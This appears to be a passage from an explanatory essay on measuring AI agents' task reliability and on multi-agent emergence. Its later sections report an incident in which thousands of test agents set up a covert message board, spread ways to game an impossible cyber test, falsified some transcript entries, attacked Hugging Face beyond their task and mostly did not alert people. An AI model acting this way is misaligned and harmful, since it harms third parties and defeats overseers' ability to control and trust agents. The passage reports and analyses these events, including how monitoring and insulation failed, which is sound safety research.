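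Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs and found that newer models were much better than an earlier version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Recovering from mistakes has therefore probably lengthened the horizons. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking a model to reconsider may lead it to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Whether the risk falls during a task

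Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of constant risk and fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

```
S(t)     =  e^(−(t/λ)^κ)
T80/T50  =  0.32^(1/κ)
```

The number λ sets the time scale, and κ sets how the risk of failure changes over time. When κ is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The risk falls over time when κ is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task seldom fail later.

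This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. Opus 4.5 puzzled him, though, because its ratio of 0.09 would require a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models.

However, a falling curve of this kind does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. In the two-group example, the risk per minute appears to fall because the hard tasks fail early, though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that if β is below 1 in METR's formula, then with a suitable mixture of difficulties, falling, constant and rising risks within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve.

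Zhao showed that repeated runs can help to separate them. Two runs of a five-hour task involve ten hours of risk in total. If the risk is constant within each task, both runs should therefore succeed as often as one run of a ten-hour task, provided the mixture of difficulties is the same at both lengths. In the table above, two runs at 4 h 51 min both succeed on 51% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 36% overall, which is also the success rate of single runs at 9 h 42 min. If the risk rises during a task, doubling the length lowers the success rate more than requiring a second success does.

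In METR's original data, requiring two successes typically affected the five leading models as much as making the task about 1.3 times as long. Taken at face value, this suggests that the risk of failure rises, and the result was statistically distinguishable from a constant or falling risk for all five. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. There was no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in either dataset.

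The method assumes, among other things, that the first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. A task's difficulty for an AI might also grow faster than the time people need to complete it. But the evidence now favours mixed difficulty over improvement during the task as the explanation for the low ratios.

The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, even though the two curves fit the data about equally well. METR says that measuring such horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

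### From steps to real work

Multiplying the success rates of single steps works best when the steps are alike. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of the same kinds of task over 10,664 runs and found that the success rate fell geometrically, meaning that each additional step multiplied it by roughly the same factor. It fell most steeply in a task where one wrong edit invalidated everything after it. Task structure mattered almost as much as model ability, so an error rate measured on one kind of task would not accurately predict success on another.

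METR's horizons do not measure single steps. Ord inferred the risk per minute from success on whole tasks, and nobody has identified a minute of human work as a component of the agent's behaviour. A good fit would therefore have been only weak evidence for composition. By contrast, He, Li and colleagues measured single steps separately, and a forecast from those steps would have been much too optimistic for their longest data-structure tasks.

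The trend across models is easier to forecast than the reliability of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the recorded times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. Extending this trend requires no knowledge of individual steps, but the trend may not hold outside METR's kind of task. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

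In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The commentator Ramez Naam sees a similar gap in company data, reporting in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

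Single-step error rates can explain why success falls as tasks get longer, and they can predict how fast it falls in a uniform task. Forecasting success on a varied task also requires knowing how difficulty is distributed, which errors share a cause, and how often the agent notices and repairs them. Researchers could measure all of these, but only by watching agents attempt whole tasks. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on progressively longer portions of the same task and deliberately inserting errors, which would show whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely or the agent recovers.

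## When many AI agents act together

Success rates for long tasks measure how agents perform alone. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By July 13, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

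The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The agents in this system were much easier to identify than features inside a network, because each had its own transcript and usually kept one name. The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

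### How isolated agents became a group

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with an impossible task looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. On the evening of July 8, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

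The agents hardly needed to negotiate a common aim, because about 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model and many faced the same obstacle. They soon worked out the data that the test asked for, and could have passed by submitting it. But they mistakenly believed that a second check would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not included. The agents used the message board to spread this false belief as well as useful discoveries.

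About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to other agents. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents took charge of particular projects, and others recruited volunteers.

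The group also developed rules that let an agent declare a "hold" on a shared resource, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not reply. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan.

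Some conventions spread by copying. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first, but other agents copied the second. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so others could verify their messages.

The board's founder thought that data stored on Hugging Face might help with the test, although Hugging Face was not part of anyone's task. Two days later, another agent found a way to obtain data from the company's servers. After a third agent confirmed this, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

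Activity fell on July 12, after many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR does not know. They included all eleven that its analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The drop is only weak evidence about how important the coordinators were, although the event resembles an experiment in which researchers remove part of a system. Many other agents stopped too, and the attack had produced nothing useful for passing the test, so activity may have fallen anyway.

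### What tests of one agent could have shown

The transcripts show some of the reasons agents gave for joining. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in how the test was scored, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some agents gave more than one reason.

These figures are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages, because an AI system assigned the labels and nobody on the investigating team checked them in detail. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests.

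Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third continued but avoided deleting or restarting anything. One agent asked whether it should email a researcher to request data, but didn't send the email after another agent vetoed the idea. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

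Testing a single agent could have revealed several of these tendencies. A tester could assign an impossible task and see whether the agent cheats, then let it find a fabricated message board and see whether it follows a stranger's instructions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. On that view, the agents were at fault as well as the connections between them. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran with reduced safeguards, so the rate of misconduct may not carry over to public products.

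Other parts of the incident depended on interaction. A lone agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it cannot learn what happens next. On the board, agents about to finish could arrange for information to reach the others afterwards. Some also risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group, occasionally under pressure from recruiters. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But by July 13 the group had not found the general method of passing that it wanted, and it is unclear how much of the coordination helped.

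Even simple sharing can make a large difference. Suppose that a plan needs three discoveries, and that each agent has an independent chance of one in a thousand of making each of them:

| Agents | Chance that someone has all three discoveries |
|---|---|
| One agent | 1 in a billion |
| 1,200 isolated agents | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,200 agents that share discoveries | about 1 in 3 |

In the last case, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, so the chance that the group makes all three is about 0.7³, or 34%. The numbers are invented, and real discoveries are not independent. But the example shows that testing agents separately, even in very large numbers, can miss what a connected group will do. It also shows that someone who knew the agents' abilities and that they could share discoveries could predict some of the group's power.

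The existence of the message board was predictable in a different way. Agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May, and OpenAI had erased one on July 6. Testing resumed the next day, and agents had a new board within 24 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Anyone who had followed these events could have expected another board from how groups of agents had behaved, rather than from examining one agent.

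The choice of Hugging Face was probably weakly emergent, because it depended on which agent found what and who read about it in time. One of the investigators titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Information that only the parts together contain

People often say that a successful group is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, try to make this claim precise. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, for example, provides one bit. The information that two sources, A and B, provide about an outcome then splits into four parts:

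```
information from A and B together
    =  redundant (available from either)  +  only in A  +  only in B  +  synergy
```

Synergy is the information that is available only from A and B jointly. The standard example is exclusive-or, a logical operation whose output is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

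If A and B are independent fair bits, someone who knows only that A is 0 still has to guess whether the output is 0 or 1. Neither A nor B alone therefore provides any information about the output, but together they determine it, which provides one full bit. The first three terms are zero, so the whole bit is synergy. If A and B were instead always equal and the output copied them, the whole bit would be redundant.

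Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. Researchers can test this without deciding whether the behaviour is surprising. The inputs to an exclusive-or carry synergistic information about its output, but anyone who knows the rule can predict that output immediately, so synergy differs from weak emergence. Synergy is also compatible with composition, because an engineer could build an exclusive-or circuit from gliders. It only rules out explaining the output by studying the parts one at a time.

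Measuring it is harder than the example suggests. The data determine only three sums of these four terms, so researchers must choose a definition for one term before they can calculate the rest. A common choice is to define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information A and B each provide alone.

Suppose the outcome is the pair (A, B), again with independent fair bits. Each source provides one bit, and together they provide two. The common definition counts one bit as redundant and therefore the other as synergy, although nothing has combined A with B. A definition that counted no redundancy here would also find no synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking whether a result holds under other definitions.

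### Ten language models play a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents based on GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

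The game is difficult for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 73 and all ten agents guess 7, their total of 70 is too low, but if they all switch to 8, the total overshoots to 80. To reach 73, three agents have to switch to 8 while the other seven stay at 7, and nobody can tell them which three should switch.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona, with details such as a name, occupation and personality. In the third, each agent received both a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

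One measure was how well two agents' current guesses together predicted both agents' next guesses. Because this outcome is a pair, as in the example above, two agents that tend to repeat themselves could appear synergistic without influencing each other. To guard against this, Riedl compared the results with shuffled data, including versions that kept each agent's behaviour over time but broke its alignment with the others. A second measure tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did when their separate predictive power was added together.

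Both measures were above their baselines in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the second measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a 5% significance test, which is no more than chance would produce. After a correction for bias, the result was statistically clearest in the plain groups and weakest in those told to think about others.

The instruction did change how the groups worked. Three agents' current guesses together predicted the group's next error only with the instruction. But these guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among the three, so the instruction seems to have aligned the agents without creating a more complex form of synergy. Personas made agents differ more consistently from one another, and the instruction strengthened these differences.

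Success still did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense in the game, where agents need to respond to the same error without all making the same correction. Riedl cautions that cause and effect are hard to separate because synergy and redundancy depend on each other and develop alongside performance.

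Three other models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results. The eight-billion-parameter version mostly failed to stop overshooting. Riedl does not claim that groups beat individuals at the game, which a single agent could solve by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers.

Later work applies the same measure inside a single model. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that measured synergy between pairs of attention heads. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. Networks with random weights lacked this pattern. Removing the synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than removing the redundant ones, so the measure can help identify parts whose joint activity matters.

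Measuring synergy among the Hugging Face agents would be much harder. The full calculation becomes impractical with six or more parts, so researchers would have to examine pairs or small groups of agents. They would also have to choose which outcome to predict. Much of what the message board achieved was redundancy, the opposite of synergy. When an agent posted a discovery, other agents gained information that only it had held, and the discovery could survive after that agent stopped.

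### General intelligence as a division of labour

Some researchers expect advanced AI to consist of many limited systems. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which highly capable AI is more likely to come from coordinating services with bounded tasks than from one all-purpose agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues make a related argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it.

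Several agents can work together on a financial report, for example. One finds company filings and market news, a second extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone.

The argument for using many agents together is mainly economic. A single model that can do everything is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards make it easier for these agents to find and hire one another. The agents may also be copies of the same model, which can exchange information quickly and need fewer layers of management than people do.

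The ability to produce the financial report is emergent in McKenzie's broad sense, because no single agent has it. But composition explains this ability just as well as it explains what a harness can do by combining calls to one model.

Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork could become generally capable quite suddenly, for example when someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks. Its ability would jump, but much as it does in Krakauer and colleagues' example of a program that starts working when somebody adds its control loop. The jump might still go unnoticed, because testers usually examine one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

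### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

An AI built from bounded services is appealing for safety. Developers can test a translation service on translation and give it access only to what it needs. If something goes wrong, they can look for the service responsible and replace it.

A group of AI agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Suppose one agent publishes a department's total pay before a new employee joins, £412,000, and another publishes the total afterwards, £460,000. If nothing else has changed, the newcomer earns £48,000. Working this out takes both figures, just as working out an exclusive-or takes both inputs, so checking each agent's output separately would find no breach of privacy.

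Tomašev and colleagues argue that groups of agents can behave harmfully in ways we might not be able to predict from the individual agents. Agents might collude or fail to coordinate. It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when many agents each contribute a little.

Many agents in the Hugging Face incident knowingly went beyond their task, so it is not a clean example of safe parts forming an unsafe whole. But it shows why a low rate of misconduct among individual agents may not be enough to keep a group safe. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing to attack, the chance that all of them would refuse would be less than one in a thousand. In a connected group, an agent that attacks can also pass its methods to the others.

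Tomašev and colleagues propose governing the system as well as the agents. They recommend four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would insulate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected the real world.

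They argue that such layers would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If each layer independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if the same weakness defeated every layer, together they could miss as many as one in ten. Using copies of one model makes this problem worse because the copies are likely to share faults. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense in isolation. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

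The incident also showed how insulation can fail. OpenAI had meant to separate the agents, but they communicated through ordinary software that they shared. An engineer who inspected only the agents and their separate environments could have missed that connection. Insulation therefore depends on the whole system, and engineers have to test it with many agents running at once.

Monitoring may be more promising because it does not require predicting exactly what a group will do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the system-level guardrails OpenAI uses for its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's assessment of its own safeguards after the event. There was also a much simpler signal on July 4, when agents used the shared software store so heavily that it stopped working, which prompted a security investigation. Traffic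 volume was a coarse-grained variable that showed something was wrong before anyone had read the agents' messages. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests three days later.
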